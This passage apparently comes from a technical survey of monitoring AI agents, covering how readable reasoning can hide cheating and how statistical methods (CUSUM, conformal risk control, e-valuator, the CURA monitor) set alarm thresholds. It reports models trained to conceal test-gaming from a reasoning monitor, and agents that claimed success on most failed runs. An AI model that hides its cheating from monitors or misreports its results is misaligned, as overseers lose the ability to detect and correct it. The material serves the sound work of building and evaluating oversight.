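The cause of the decline is still unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning during training, and it doesn't attribute the greater control to the model's architecture. But architecture could matter more in later models. Fortune (2026), in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms*, describes experts' concern about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing it down. The experts feared that other companies would follow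 Astra's precedent and take the technique further, until no readable reasoning was left.

### Training an agent on its monitor's score

If a developer tries to improve an agent by penalising it whenever a monitor raises an alarm, the agent can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by writing less about its bad behaviour, and the score is the same in both cases.

Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point if its code passes the visible tests and loses 1 point if a monitor finds cheating in its reasoning. An agent that cheats openly passes the tests but gets caught, so it scores 0. An agent that works honestly and solves 40% of its tasks scores 0.4 on average. An agent that cheats without mentioning it in its reasoning scores 1. Training for a higher score would favour the third agent, and the monitor's alarm rate would fall while cheating became more common.

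Baker and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this problem in 2025. According to Dhoot and colleagues' summary, training a model against a monitor can obscure its reasoning without stopping the underlying behaviour.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reproduced such a case and tried to repair it. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to pass visible programming tests while avoiding detection by a monitor of its reasoning, then picked a version that often concealed its cheating and cheated on 86.3% of problems. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating and flagged 2.9% of the other solutions, so an alarm was slightly more likely when the model had not cheated. Because they chose this version for its concealment, the figures show how badly monitoring can fail but can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

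For the repair, they rewarded reasoning that made the model's output more predictable. The reward compares the probability of an output after its own reasoning with the average probability of that output after several alternative traces for the same problem:

Reward = log(probability after own reasoning ÷ average probability over the traces) ÷ length of the output

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after one alternative, the average is 0.5, and the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.5 is 0.47 before dividing by length. If both probabilities are the same, the reward is 0, because the reasoning gives no information about what the model will do. This training uses no monitor, so the model isn't rewarded for avoiding one. The training also limits how much the output after a given piece of reasoning can change, which makes it harder for the model to invent a private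 code.

| Version of the model | Cheating | Cheating detected | Other solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to conceal | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired without the constraint | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired with the constraint | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The repair made cheating rarer and easier to detect, but the monitor still missed most of what remained.

Reasoning can also become less informative when nobody trains against a monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly, and a judge's rating of the reasoning's completeness and readability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on GPQA-Diamond. Their repair method recovered 56.3% of the loss and kept about 80% of the reduction in length. Dhoot and colleagues studied successive versions of the open model OLMo-3 and found that after training on example responses, it often followed hints but was most likely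 to acknowledge them. After training on preferences between responses, it followed fewer hints but more often presented the suggested answer as its own conclusion.

Refraining from training directly on the reasoning therefore removes one source of distortion but not all of them. Anthropic (2025) reported that it had continued to refrain from such training with Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's account of Astra suggests that monitorability can decline even without strong direct pressure on the reasoning. An operator who repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions to reduce alarms could also distort the reasoning, though to a lesser degree, because some rewrites will change what the agent writes more than what it does.

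### Which failures the text can still reveal

A monitor can be useful without a complete account of the agent's computation, as long as the text contains enough evidence to predict failure. The main argument for expecting such evidence is that a model has to write out intermediate steps when a task is too hard to do without them (Emmons and colleagues, 2025). The results with complex hints support this argument, as does the finding that DeepSeek-R1's text kept pace with its activations on hard science questions.

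This covers failures that develop through extended reasoning, such as a misread specification that shapes a long plan, a mistaken derivation, or a scheme for passing tests that takes several steps to devise. It also covers cases where a model discloses more than it needs to. In Dhoot and colleagues' tests of several kinds of complex hint, the rate at which a model followed a hint without disclosing it never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and hint type, even where the model could find the answer without written reasoning. This disclosure seems habitual rather than necessary, so further training could remove it.

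The argument doesn't cover decisions that take little computation, such as accepting a simple hint, calling a familiar tool or skipping a test. As models improve, more decisions fall into this group. When a hint required multiplying large numbers, written reasoning raised most models' accuracy substantially, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 percentage points. OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning may have increased about tenfold.

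Monitoring actions can partly compensate when the written reasoning doesn't reflect what the agent computes. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be recognisable without the reasoning, but it is often impossible to tell from actions alone whether poor work was deliberate or an honest mistake. An admission in the reasoning that it was deliberate is then valuable evidence, though the lack of one is only weak evidence of a mistake.

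In the invented run, the agent needed almost no reasoning to decide to skip the full test suite, so the cause of that decision may never appear in the text. But if the agent wrote "I haven't run the other tests" at step 7, that would be good grounds for a monitor to raise an alarm.

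## Turning step scores into an alarm with a set false-alarm rate

An operator who can accept alarms on 5% of successful runs needs a threshold that gives that rate. Most monitors check a run at every step, so a single run has many chances to raise a false alarm, and a threshold that looks strict for one step can be far too loose for a whole run. Several statistical methods can keep false alarms within a set limit even when the score is a poor guide to failure, but the monitor then catches few failures.

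### False alarms over repeated checks

Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm at each step of a successful 50-step run. If the steps are independent, the chance of no false alarm during the run is 0.99^50 = 0.605, so the monitor flags about 39.5% of these runs. With a chance p per step and n steps, the false-alarm rate per run is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Steps in the run | 1% chance per step | 5% chance per step |
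|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% |

To keep the rate at 5% over 50 independent steps, the chance per step would have to be about 0.1%.

The steps of a real run are rarely independent. An agent on a hard but solvable task may have low confidence at every step, so false alarms bunch together in a few runs. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that without knowing how the steps are related, one can say only that the false-alarm rate per run lies between p and n × p. In the example, that range is 1% to 50%, which is too wide for choosing a threshold.

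It is better to set the threshold using the highest score in each run, because a run triggers an alarm if and only if that score exceeds the threshold. If 4 of 100 past successful runs had a highest score above 2.5, a threshold of 2.5 would have flagged 4% of them, regardless of how long they were or how closely their steps were related.

Retries also increase the chance of a false alarm on each task. If an agent makes ten independent attempts at a task and the monitor flags 5% of successful attempts, it will raise at least one false alarm on 40.1% of tasks where every attempt succeeds. An operator should decide whether the false-alarm limit applies to attempts or to tasks before choosing a threshold.

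### Combining signals into one score

Stated confidence runs from 0 to 100, while a count of repeated calls may only reach 3 or 4. To combine them, a monitor first standardises each signal against past successful runs, as in the distance measure described earlier. It also reverses the sign of signals for which a low value is bad, such as confidence.

Suppose that in successful runs, uncertainty (100 minus stated confidence) averages 30 with a standard deviation of 15, and repeated calls average 0.2 per step with a standard deviation of 0.4. A step with an uncertainty of 60 and one repeated call is two standard deviations above the mean on both signals, so its combined score is 2 + 2 = 4. Without the repeated call, the score would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

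Adding two signals can count the same evidence twice if both grow as the run gets longer, as loop counts and output length do. A logistic regression trained on past runs with known outcomes can give such signals smaller weights, but the training data must include failed runs as well as successful ones.

Averaging can also hide a problem that appears in only one signal. If one of 11 signals is five standard deviations above normal and the rest are at their means, the average is only 0.45 standard deviations above normal. Using the highest signal instead avoids this but creates more chances for a false alarm, as extra steps do. Choosing the threshold from the peaks of the combined score accounts for both the number of signals and the number of steps.

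Dubey tested a combination of two detectors on 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced faults. One detector predicts each step from the steps before it, and the other measures each step's distance from normal without using earlier steps. Both detectors found 372 of the faults, only the first found 273, only the second found 57, and neither found 300. A logistic regression combining the two had a mean AUROC of 0.826 across datasets, compared with 0.802 and 0.807 for the detectors separately. On seven of eight datasets, however, it did no better than the better single detector. The combination is therefore most useful when an operator doesn't know in advance which detector suits the agent.

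### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A failing run may have many slightly abnormal steps and no extreme one. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that adds up such small departures. E. S. Page published it in 1954. If S is the standardised score at the current step, the monitor updates a running total W:

W = max(0, W + S − k)

W starts at 0, and the monitor raises an alarm when W reaches the threshold. The constant k allows for ordinary variation. In the following example, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 2.

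| Step | Score S | W + S − 0.5 | New W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The alarm comes at step 5, although no single score reaches 2. In normal steps S averages 0, so W tends to fall by 0.5 per step until it returns to 0. W never goes below 0, so a long stretch of good steps can't offset later trouble. Operators commonly set k to half the shift they want to detect, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

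The same calculation works for stated confidence in the invented run. Suppose confidence in past successful runs averaged 70, with a standard deviation of 15. The drop to 40 at step 4 then scores 2, so a rule that raises an alarm whenever a single step reaches 2 would interrupt the run there. With CUSUM, W is 1.5 at step 4 and 1.67 at step 5, then falls to 0.17 when the test passes at step 6 and to 0 at step 7. CUSUM avoids interrupting the useful repair, but it also misses the failure at the end because stated confidence gives no evidence of it.

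Repeated checks can still cause false alarms with CUSUM. If a run lasts long enough, ordinary variation will eventually push W over any threshold, so the threshold has to be set from the peak values of W in realistic past runs.

### A system that detects and repairs failures

Dubey's detection-and-repair system, published in August 2026, applies CUSUM to several groups of signals, which the paper calls channels. The first channel represents the text of the step, the second its token uncertainty, and the third its action, including the tool used, the time taken and any error. The monitor works as follows:

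1. For each channel, small recurrent networks predict the next step from the steps so far. Only their final layers need training, on successful runs alone, which takes 1.7 seconds.
2. The monitor measures how far the actual step departs from the prediction, relative to the errors normally seen in successful runs.
3. It keeps a separate CUSUM total for each channel.
4. It uses the highest of the three totals as the run's current score.
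5. It raises an alarm if this score exceeds a threshold chosen from the peak scores of other successful runs.

In a simulation, this separate accumulation contributed more to performance than the type of network did. Another kind of recurrent network with the same arrangement did better than Dubey's, though it took 68 seconds to train.

The monitor's recall varied greatly between types of fault. The table gives the range of recall for each type across nine sets of recorded runs, excluding sets without that fault.

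| Fault | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Cascade of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Sudden change of goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| Malformed tool result | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

The monitor is good at detecting changes in an agent's behaviour but poor at detecting bad information that leaves the behaviour unchanged. Adding a channel that checks the content of tool results raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%. Removing token uncertainty from four sets of runs did not change AUROC, so the monitor should also work for hosted models that don't provide log-probabilities.

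Using history helped most when a fault occurred early. The predictive monitor detected 9 percentage points more faults than the detector without history when at most three steps followed the fault, and 40 points more when nine or more did. Having few steps after a fault can be a serious limit, as in AFTraj-2K, an external collection where 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the fault. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.745 on this collection, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random alarms would have caught.

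Dubey also compared the monitor with simple checks that need no threshold. These checks suit tasks in which an agent looks up figures and reports a total. One recalculates the total from the tool results, and another confirms that the agent made every required tool call.

| Method | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Recalculating the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
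| Recalculating the total and checking required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, which biases the results in the checks' favour. But on 120 later runs, the unchanged checks still caught 93% of failures and flagged none of 64 successful runs. An exact check like this is the better choice where a task allows one, but for many tasks no program can recompute the right answer from the record.

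The repair results come from runs flagged by the checks, not by the CUSUM alarms. Dubey rolled 55 failed runs back to the last fact-gathering step and tried several ways of continuing from there, with three repeats each.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 16% |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
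| The finding, including values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the 45% result is significantly better than a fresh attempt. Recovery was no higher when the agent received a message with values than when it learned only which check had failed, even though the message with values contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 runs. The repairs broke no successful runs, because the checks had not flagged any.

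Repairs triggered by the monitor's own alarms were less successful. In 25 live runs with five types of introduced fault, retrying fixed 4 of the 5 sudden changes of goal and none of the other faults. When the tool was broken, a retry returned the same broken result. When the agent was stuck in a loop, the main benefit was stopping it after 10 steps instead of 30.

The monitor's 17% false-alarm rate in the comparison with the checks suggests a weakness in the threshold. The threshold is a plain percentile of past peak scores and does not account for how few runs that percentile is based on. Conformal risk control and related methods do account for this.

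### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control keeps the average false-alarm rate below a target. It uses a calibration set, which consists of past runs with known outcomes that played no part in building the monitor. For false alarms, only the successful runs matter. If n of them are available and k would trigger an alarm at a given threshold, the threshold is acceptable when

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target

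The operator chooses the most sensitive threshold that meets this condition. With 99 successful runs and a target of 5%, (k + 1) ÷ 100 must be at most 0.05, so at most 4 of the 99 runs may trigger an alarm.

The added 1 stands for the next run. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the 99 past ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the runs are ranked by peak score. The threshold is the fifth-highest past peak, so the new run triggers an alarm only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5 in 100 chance of happening. This holds whatever the distribution of the scores and however the steps within a run are related.

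The method needs at least 19 successful runs for a 5% target, because even with no alarms, 1 ÷ (n + 1) has to be at most 0.05, where n is the number of successful runs. *ConfGuard* (2026), which monitors agents used to predict machine maintenance, gives the same minimum. It also notes that a weak predictor makes the monitor worse at detecting problems but does not push the expected false-alarm rate above the target.

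The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. With 99 runs and the threshold at the fifth-highest peak, the true rate would be above 5% for about 44% of calibration sets and above 8% for about 9% of them. An operator who calibrates once and uses the threshold for months may want a stronger guarantee.

### Learn-then-Test and upper confidence bounds

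Learn-then-Test, a general method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, runs a statistical test on each possible threshold. The test assumes that the threshold's true false-alarm rate is above the limit, and accepts the threshold only if the calibration runs would be very unlikely under that assumption.

Suppose the limit is 5% and no alarm occurs on n independent successful runs. If the true rate were 5% or more, the chance of this would be at most 0.95^n. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

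0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.95 = 58.4

The operator therefore needs 59 successful runs. This number grows quickly for stricter limits, and a single alarm in the calibration set raises it by more than half.

| Limit on the false-alarm rate | Runs needed with no alarms | Runs needed with one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

With 99 successful runs and a 5% limit, this method allows only one alarm, whereas conformal risk control allows four. The threshold is therefore higher and the monitor misses more failures. In return, at least 95% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is within the limit.

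Testing many thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck. A simple solution is to test them in order from strictest to most sensitive and stop at the first that fails.

The operator can also choose a threshold using an upper confidence bound, which is the highest false-alarm rate that is still plausible given the calibration runs. The operator calculates this bound for each threshold and picks the most sensitive threshold whose bound is within the limit. With 99 calibration runs and a 5% limit, the threshold can raise at most one false alarm, because one alarm gives a bound of about 4.7% and two give about 6.2%.

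### Accumulating a likelihood ratio with e-valuator

The methods so far choose a threshold but leave the score unchanged. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, also transform the score, so that it measures how much the run so far resembles past failures rather than past successes. At each step, e-valuator calculates a likelihood ratio:

M = probability of the scores so far in failed runs ÷ probability of the same scores in successful runs

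M starts at 1. As a simple example, suppose each step's score is either "good" or "bad", steps are independent, and bad scores occur at 40% of steps in failed runs and 10% in successful ones. Each bad score then multiplies M by 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4, and each good score multiplies it by 0.6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.67.

| Step | Score | M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | 4.0 |
| 2 | Good | 2.7 |
| 3 | Bad | 10.7 |
| 4 | Bad | 42.7 |

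For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the threshold is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, so the alarm comes at step 4.

This threshold limits false alarms however often the monitor checks. In a successful run, the average multiplier at each step is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1, so M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and plays a fair game. A gambler who stops on reaching 20 units still finishes with at most 1 unit on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound, called Ville's inequality, covers the whole run, so the same threshold works for a run of any length.

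The logarithm of M adds up evidence over the steps, much as CUSUM does. CUSUM resets to 0 after good steps, so it can react faster when trouble starts late. But resetting breaks the fair-game argument, so a CUSUM threshold always has to come from past runs.

*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses the same kind of guarantee for agents that retrieve documents and call tools. It keeps a running total that grows when risk exceeds a target. When the total reaches 1 divided by the accepted false-alarm probability, the agent can be stopped or handed to a person.

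In practice, nobody knows the exact probabilities, so e-valuator estimates M. For each step number, it trains a logistic regression to predict success from the scores so far. If g is the predicted probability of success and π is the overall success rate, then

M = (1 − g) ÷ g × π ÷ (1 − π)

If 60% of runs succeed overall and the predicted chance of success at step 3 is 20%, M is (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 6. Errors in these predictions can make M grow slightly on average in successful runs, and the threshold of 20 then no longer guarantees a 5% false-alarm rate.

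E-valuator's main version therefore replaces 1 ÷ 0.05 with a threshold based on a separate set of successful runs. It calculates the peak of M in each run and picks the threshold with the same kind of confidence bound as before, which Sadhuka and colleagues call a probably approximately correct (PAC) threshold. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, they aim for a rate of 4.5% with 99.5% confidence, which requires at least 116 successful runs. They also use half of the calibration data to train the predictors, so an operator would need about 232 successful runs in total. With fewer runs, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

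### E-valuator on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six datasets, three of mathematics problems and three of questions. For three of the six, an agent used tools and Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated its chance of success after each call. For the other three, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned step by step and a process reward model scored each step. These scores were weak, with AUROCs between 0.592 and 0.700. The researchers used 20% of each dataset for calibration and repeated the tests on 50 random splits.

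E-valuator kept false alarms within the limit on all six datasets, with the highest or joint-highest recall among the methods that did so. The table shows results for HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with the limit set at 40%.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the original score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated M with a version of the 1 ÷ limit threshold | 41% | 84% |
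| E-valuator with a PAC threshold | 31% | 78% |
| Original score with a PAC threshold | 12% | 36% |

The last two rows compare the methods at different false-alarm rates. The PAC threshold on the original score produced less than a third of the false alarms allowed, probably because a language model asked for a probability tends to repeat a few round numbers. If many successful runs share the same lowest score, a slightly more sensitive threshold flags all of them. The likelihood ratio takes more distinct values, so its false-alarm rate can come closer to the limit. The table therefore shows that e-valuator makes fuller use of the allowed rate, but not that it ranks runs better. A 40% false-alarm rate is also much higher than most operators would accept.

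On the MATH dataset with a 30% false-alarm limit, e-valuator stopped failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps, while the other methods took at least 6.8. The token savings were modest. At one setting, e-valuator used 84% of the original tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, but skipping 16% of the problems at random would have saved about as much and kept about 84%. Its best result on any dataset was to keep 90% of the correct answers with 80% of the tokens.

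These experiments also show why a calibrated score doesn't control false alarms, even if its probabilities are accurate. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, applied here to 20,000 runs, 19,800 runs score 0.5% and 99 of them succeed, while the other 200 score 50% and 100 of them succeed. An operator who wants a 1% false-alarm rate might raise an alarm whenever the score is below 1%, but this flags 99 of the 199 successful runs, or about 50%. The score gives the chance that a flagged run will succeed, while the false-alarm rate is the chance that a successful run gets flagged, and the two depend differently on how common success is.

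### The methods compared on mathematics and harmful content

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods: conformal risk control, an upper confidence bound, and e-valuator with each of its two thresholds. The first two apply a single threshold to the original score at every step. All four received the same scores and calibration set.

For mathematics, the monitors tracked solutions to MATH problems written by two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored each step. For harmful content, the monitors tracked single responses from the FineHarm dataset and conversations from the Anthropic Red Teaming dataset, in which people tried to make a model misbehave. In these two datasets, a "failed run" is a response or conversation with harmful output.

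| Data | Source of the scores | False alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Trained step scorer | Within the limit, with one exception | Highest for e-valuator with 1 ÷ limit when limits were low |
| FineHarm | Classifier trained on this dataset | Within the limit | Highest for the two single-threshold methods, close to 100% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | Within the limit | Highest for e-valuator with PAC, but all below 80% |

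The exception was e-valuator with the 1 ÷ limit threshold, which exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, so its high recall there came partly from raising more false alarms than allowed. On MATH, the PAC version of e-valuator and the upper confidence bound had about the same recall. Conformal risk control caught more failures than the upper confidence bound, as expected from its less cautious threshold.

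The two single-threshold methods raised their alarms earlier on all three datasets. On MATH, they raised them about halfway through a failing solution, while both versions of e-valuator took much longer. But the study averages the delay only over failures that a method catches, so a more sensitive monitor can look slower even if it is no slower on any failure. For example, if one monitor catches five failures halfway through and another catches the same five at the same point plus five more at the very end, their average delays are 50% and 75%. This effect could explain part of the difference on MATH, where e-valuator caught more failures, but not on FineHarm, where it caught fewer.

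Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a single calibrated threshold can compete with e-valuator. Sadhuka and colleagues tested nearly the same method, the PAC threshold on the original score, and found that it could not. Much of the conflict is probably due to Sadhuka and colleagues using weaker scores, since combining scores from several steps helps more when each score is less informative. A single threshold is also easier to set up, because it needs no failed runs and no predictor for each step.

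The source of the scores mattered more than the choice of method. In a test on Mistral's solutions, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the trained step scorer with the lowest token log-probability in each step, which takes almost no computation. With the false-alarm limit near 30%, recall fell from over 90% to about 50%. Raising alarms on a random 30% of runs would catch 30% of failures, so the log-probabilities still help detect failures, but much less than the trained scorer does.

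None of these datasets contains an agent that changes files or operates a computer. The tool-using agents in the e-valuator tests answered questions and solved mathematics problems, and Schirmer and colleagues monitored only text.

### What each guarantee assumes

| Method | What it limits | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | The average false-alarm rate over possible calibration sets | Calibration runs and new runs are exchangeable |
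| Learn-then-Test or an upper confidence bound | The false-alarm rate of the chosen threshold, with 95% confidence | Calibration runs and new runs are independent and come from the same source |
| E-valuator with the 1 ÷ limit threshold | The chance of a false alarm at any point in a run | The likelihood ratio is exact |
| E-valuator with a PAC threshold | The false-alarm rate of the chosen threshold, with set confidence | As for an upper confidence bound, using runs that did not train the predictors |

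Runs are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so the next run could just as well have been any of the earlier ones. Independence is a stricter condition. Ten attempts at each of six tasks don't give 60 independent runs, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar scores. One of Gao's tests, on agents that use a web browser, had only 23 independent groups of successful runs for calibration. Even a 10% limit on false alarms with 95% confidence requires 29, so the monitor could not set a threshold and raised no alarms.

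All four methods also assume correct labels. If some calibration runs are labelled successful but contain an undetected fault, their high scores raise the threshold and the monitor misses more failures. The guarantees apply only to the average over all successful runs, so a monitor with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% may flag 1% of successful runs on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones.

The assumption of a common source is hard to meet because operators change models, tools and tasks after calibration. Gao calibrated a monitor for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the data an agent reads. The certified limit on the monitor's false-alarm rate was 10%, but the rate on new tasks was 18.7%. If the new tasks had come from the same source as the old ones, the probability of a rate at least this high would have been about 0.2%.

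These guarantees don't ensure that the monitor will detect failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm meets every limit on false alarms. A high AUROC doesn't ensure detection either. Suppose 10% of successful runs score higher than every failed run, and the other 90% score lower than every failed run. The AUROC is 0.90, but a threshold that flags at most 5% of successful runs catches no failures, because every failed run scores below it.

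Gao found a similar case. A probe on the agent's activations had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit, it caught none of the 38 tasks on which an attack had succeeded at least once. The limit applied to groups of ten attempts, which required a higher threshold and partly explains why the probe missed them all. Monitors did better in two simpler tests, also at a 5% limit. One that detected high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of them, and one that predicted whether a model would refuse a request had an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72%.

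An operator who cares most about missed failures can limit those instead of false alarms. Conformal risk control then uses the same calculation on failed runs. With 99 failed runs and a 5% limit, the threshold may miss at most 4 of them. Schirmer and colleagues tested this on MATH and kept missed failures within the limit, but false alarms were high, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose solutions were mostly correct. They say e-valuator cannot do this, although Sadhuka and colleagues point out that one can swap the roles of successful and failed runs. With either method, the operator can fix one of the two error rates, and the quality of the scores determines the other.

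## A complete alarm system for a computer-use agent, with its results

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) monitors computer-use agents, which work through screenshots, mouse clicks and keystrokes. It adds several behavioural signals into a CUSUM total and uses Learn-then-Test to choose the alarm threshold. The paper also tests what happens when someone acts on the alarms. With false alarms limited to 10%, the monitor caught 42.3% of failures, mostly long runs in which the agent visibly struggled.

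### Success claims at the end of failed runs

The monitored agent has three parts, all running on the model qwen3.7-plus. A feasibility gate checks whether the task is possible, a planner writes a list of milestones, and an executor carries out the plan in up to 100 steps. The agent attempted 361 tasks from the version of the OSWorld benchmark described in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). According to *Work Agents* (2026), OSWorld checks the resulting files and application states with a script for each task, so the verdict does not rely on the agent's own report. The agent fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71.

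Of the 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and a content filter at the model's provider stopped one. Only three of the 64 claims acknowledged any obstacle. The executor has a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 model calls. Its reasoning was often less confident than its final claim. In one failed run it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles", and in another it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, but it reported success in both.

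The executor's instructions partly explain this. They reserve the failure tool for unrecoverable errors and tell the executor not to second-guess the gate, although another passage tells it to use the tool as soon as a task seems impossible. In four of the seven impossible tasks that the gate wrongly passed, the executor correctly concluded in its reasoning that the task was impossible, but then deferred to the gate.

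Other agents also falsely claim success. *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark of robot control, found that Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by claiming success, and Codex ended 70.9% of its failed attempts that way. Kumar and colleagues ran the small open-weight agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B on the same desktop tasks as the main agent, and 44.9% of its success claims were correct, compared with 80.7% of the main agent's.

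The paper also reports that the small agent declared failure 142 times, and suggests that greater capability removed the tendency to report trouble. The evidence for this is weak because the two agents had different software and instructions. Also, 147 of the small agent's runs reached the step limit, so many of the 142 declared failures may be runs that the limit ended.

### The signals

CURA computes one set of signals for finished runs and a slightly different set for the live alarm. The table shows how well each signal, used alone on whole runs, separated failed runs from successful ones.

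| Signal | AUROC | Part of the live alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 0.802 | Yes |
| Largest deviation from successful steps | 0.788 | Yes |
| Rate of pivot phrases | 0.760 | Yes |
| Largest screen surprise | 0.741 | Yes |
| Number of steps | 0.702 | No |
| Entropy of screens visited | 0.690 | Yes |
| Say–do gap | 0.686 | No |
| Screen novelty | 0.665 | Yes |
| Use of the Escape key | 0.603 | No |

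Pivot phrases are wordings that suggest a change of course, such as "going in circles", "not working" and "try again". Before each step, the monitor searches the reasoning for sixteen fixed patterns, which Kumar and colleagues chose before running any monitoring experiments. At least one pattern appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Failed runs also had about three times as many pivot phrases per ten model calls (3.47 against 1.06), so their greater length doesn't fully explain the difference. Some of the patterns, such as "instead of" and "alternative", are common in ordinary planning, which may be why so many successful runs contained one.

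A step has a say–do gap if the agent's reasoning contains a phrase indicating a change of course (a pivot phrase) but its action matches one of the previous three. Before comparing actions, the monitor divides click coordinates by 50 and rounds them, so clicks at (612, 340) and (590, 355) both become (12, 7).

The deviation signal, which the paper calls execution physiology, uses four measurements of each step: how much the screen changed, how long the step took, how many tokens the model wrote, and how long its reasoning was. The monitor compares each measurement v with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of successful steps of the same type:

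Deviation = ½ Σ ((v − μ) ÷ σ)² + Σ log σ

If every σ is 1, the second sum is 0. A step that is one standard deviation from the mean on all four measurements then scores 2, and a step that is three standard deviations slower than the mean but average on the other three measurements scores 4.5. Because each type of action has its own averages, a duration that is slow for a click can be normal for a shell command.

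For screen surprise, an image encoder turns each screenshot into a vector of 768 numbers. A linear model, trained only on successful runs, predicts the next vector from the current one, the step number and some measurements of the step. Surprise is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual vectors. The model's inputs don't include which action the agent took, so surprise can be high even when the action was sensible and worked as intended.

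The last two signals track movement between screens. The first is the entropy of the agent's visits to screens, where nearly identical screenshots count as one screen. The second is novelty, a moving average of how much each screenshot differs from earlier ones. The monitor treats low novelty as a sign of trouble.

The agent's software already records everything these signals need. CURA runs the image encoder once per step and never calls a language model. It needs the agent's reasoning text, or at least a summary, to find pivot phrases.

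### Combining the signals and setting the threshold

The live alarm works as follows:

1. Divide the past successful runs into a fitting set and a calibration set.
2. Use the fitting set to train the screen predictor and to find the normal range of every signal.
3. At each step of a new run, standardise the six live signals, reverse the sign of novelty, and add them up to get the step's score S.
4. Update the CUSUM total W, with k set to 0.5.
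5. Raise an alarm when W reaches the threshold that Learn-then-Test selected on the calibration set.

At the 10% limit on false alarms, the threshold is 16.97. If all six signals are one standard deviation worse than normal, S is 6 and W rises by 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 per step. Starting from 0, W reaches 16.5 after three such steps and crosses the threshold on the fourth.

The threshold is chosen without using failed runs. This suits a reliable agent, which produces many successes and few failures, but the operator still needs some failed runs to find out how many failures the alarm catches.

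### Results at three limits

The guarantee holds with 95% confidence. The counts and precision below follow from the published percentages.

| False-alarm limit | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Precision | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.70 | 20 of 71 (28.2%) | 7 of 290 (2.4%) | 74% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 16.97 | 30 of 71 (42.3%) | 19 of 290 (6.6%) | 61% | 31 steps |
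| 20% | 5.47 | 43 of 71 (60.6%) | 46 of 290 (15.9%) | 48% | 19 steps |

The long lead times apply only to the failures that the alarm caught. Half of all failed runs lasted 23 steps or fewer, so a median lead of 31 steps means the alarm mainly caught unusually long runs.

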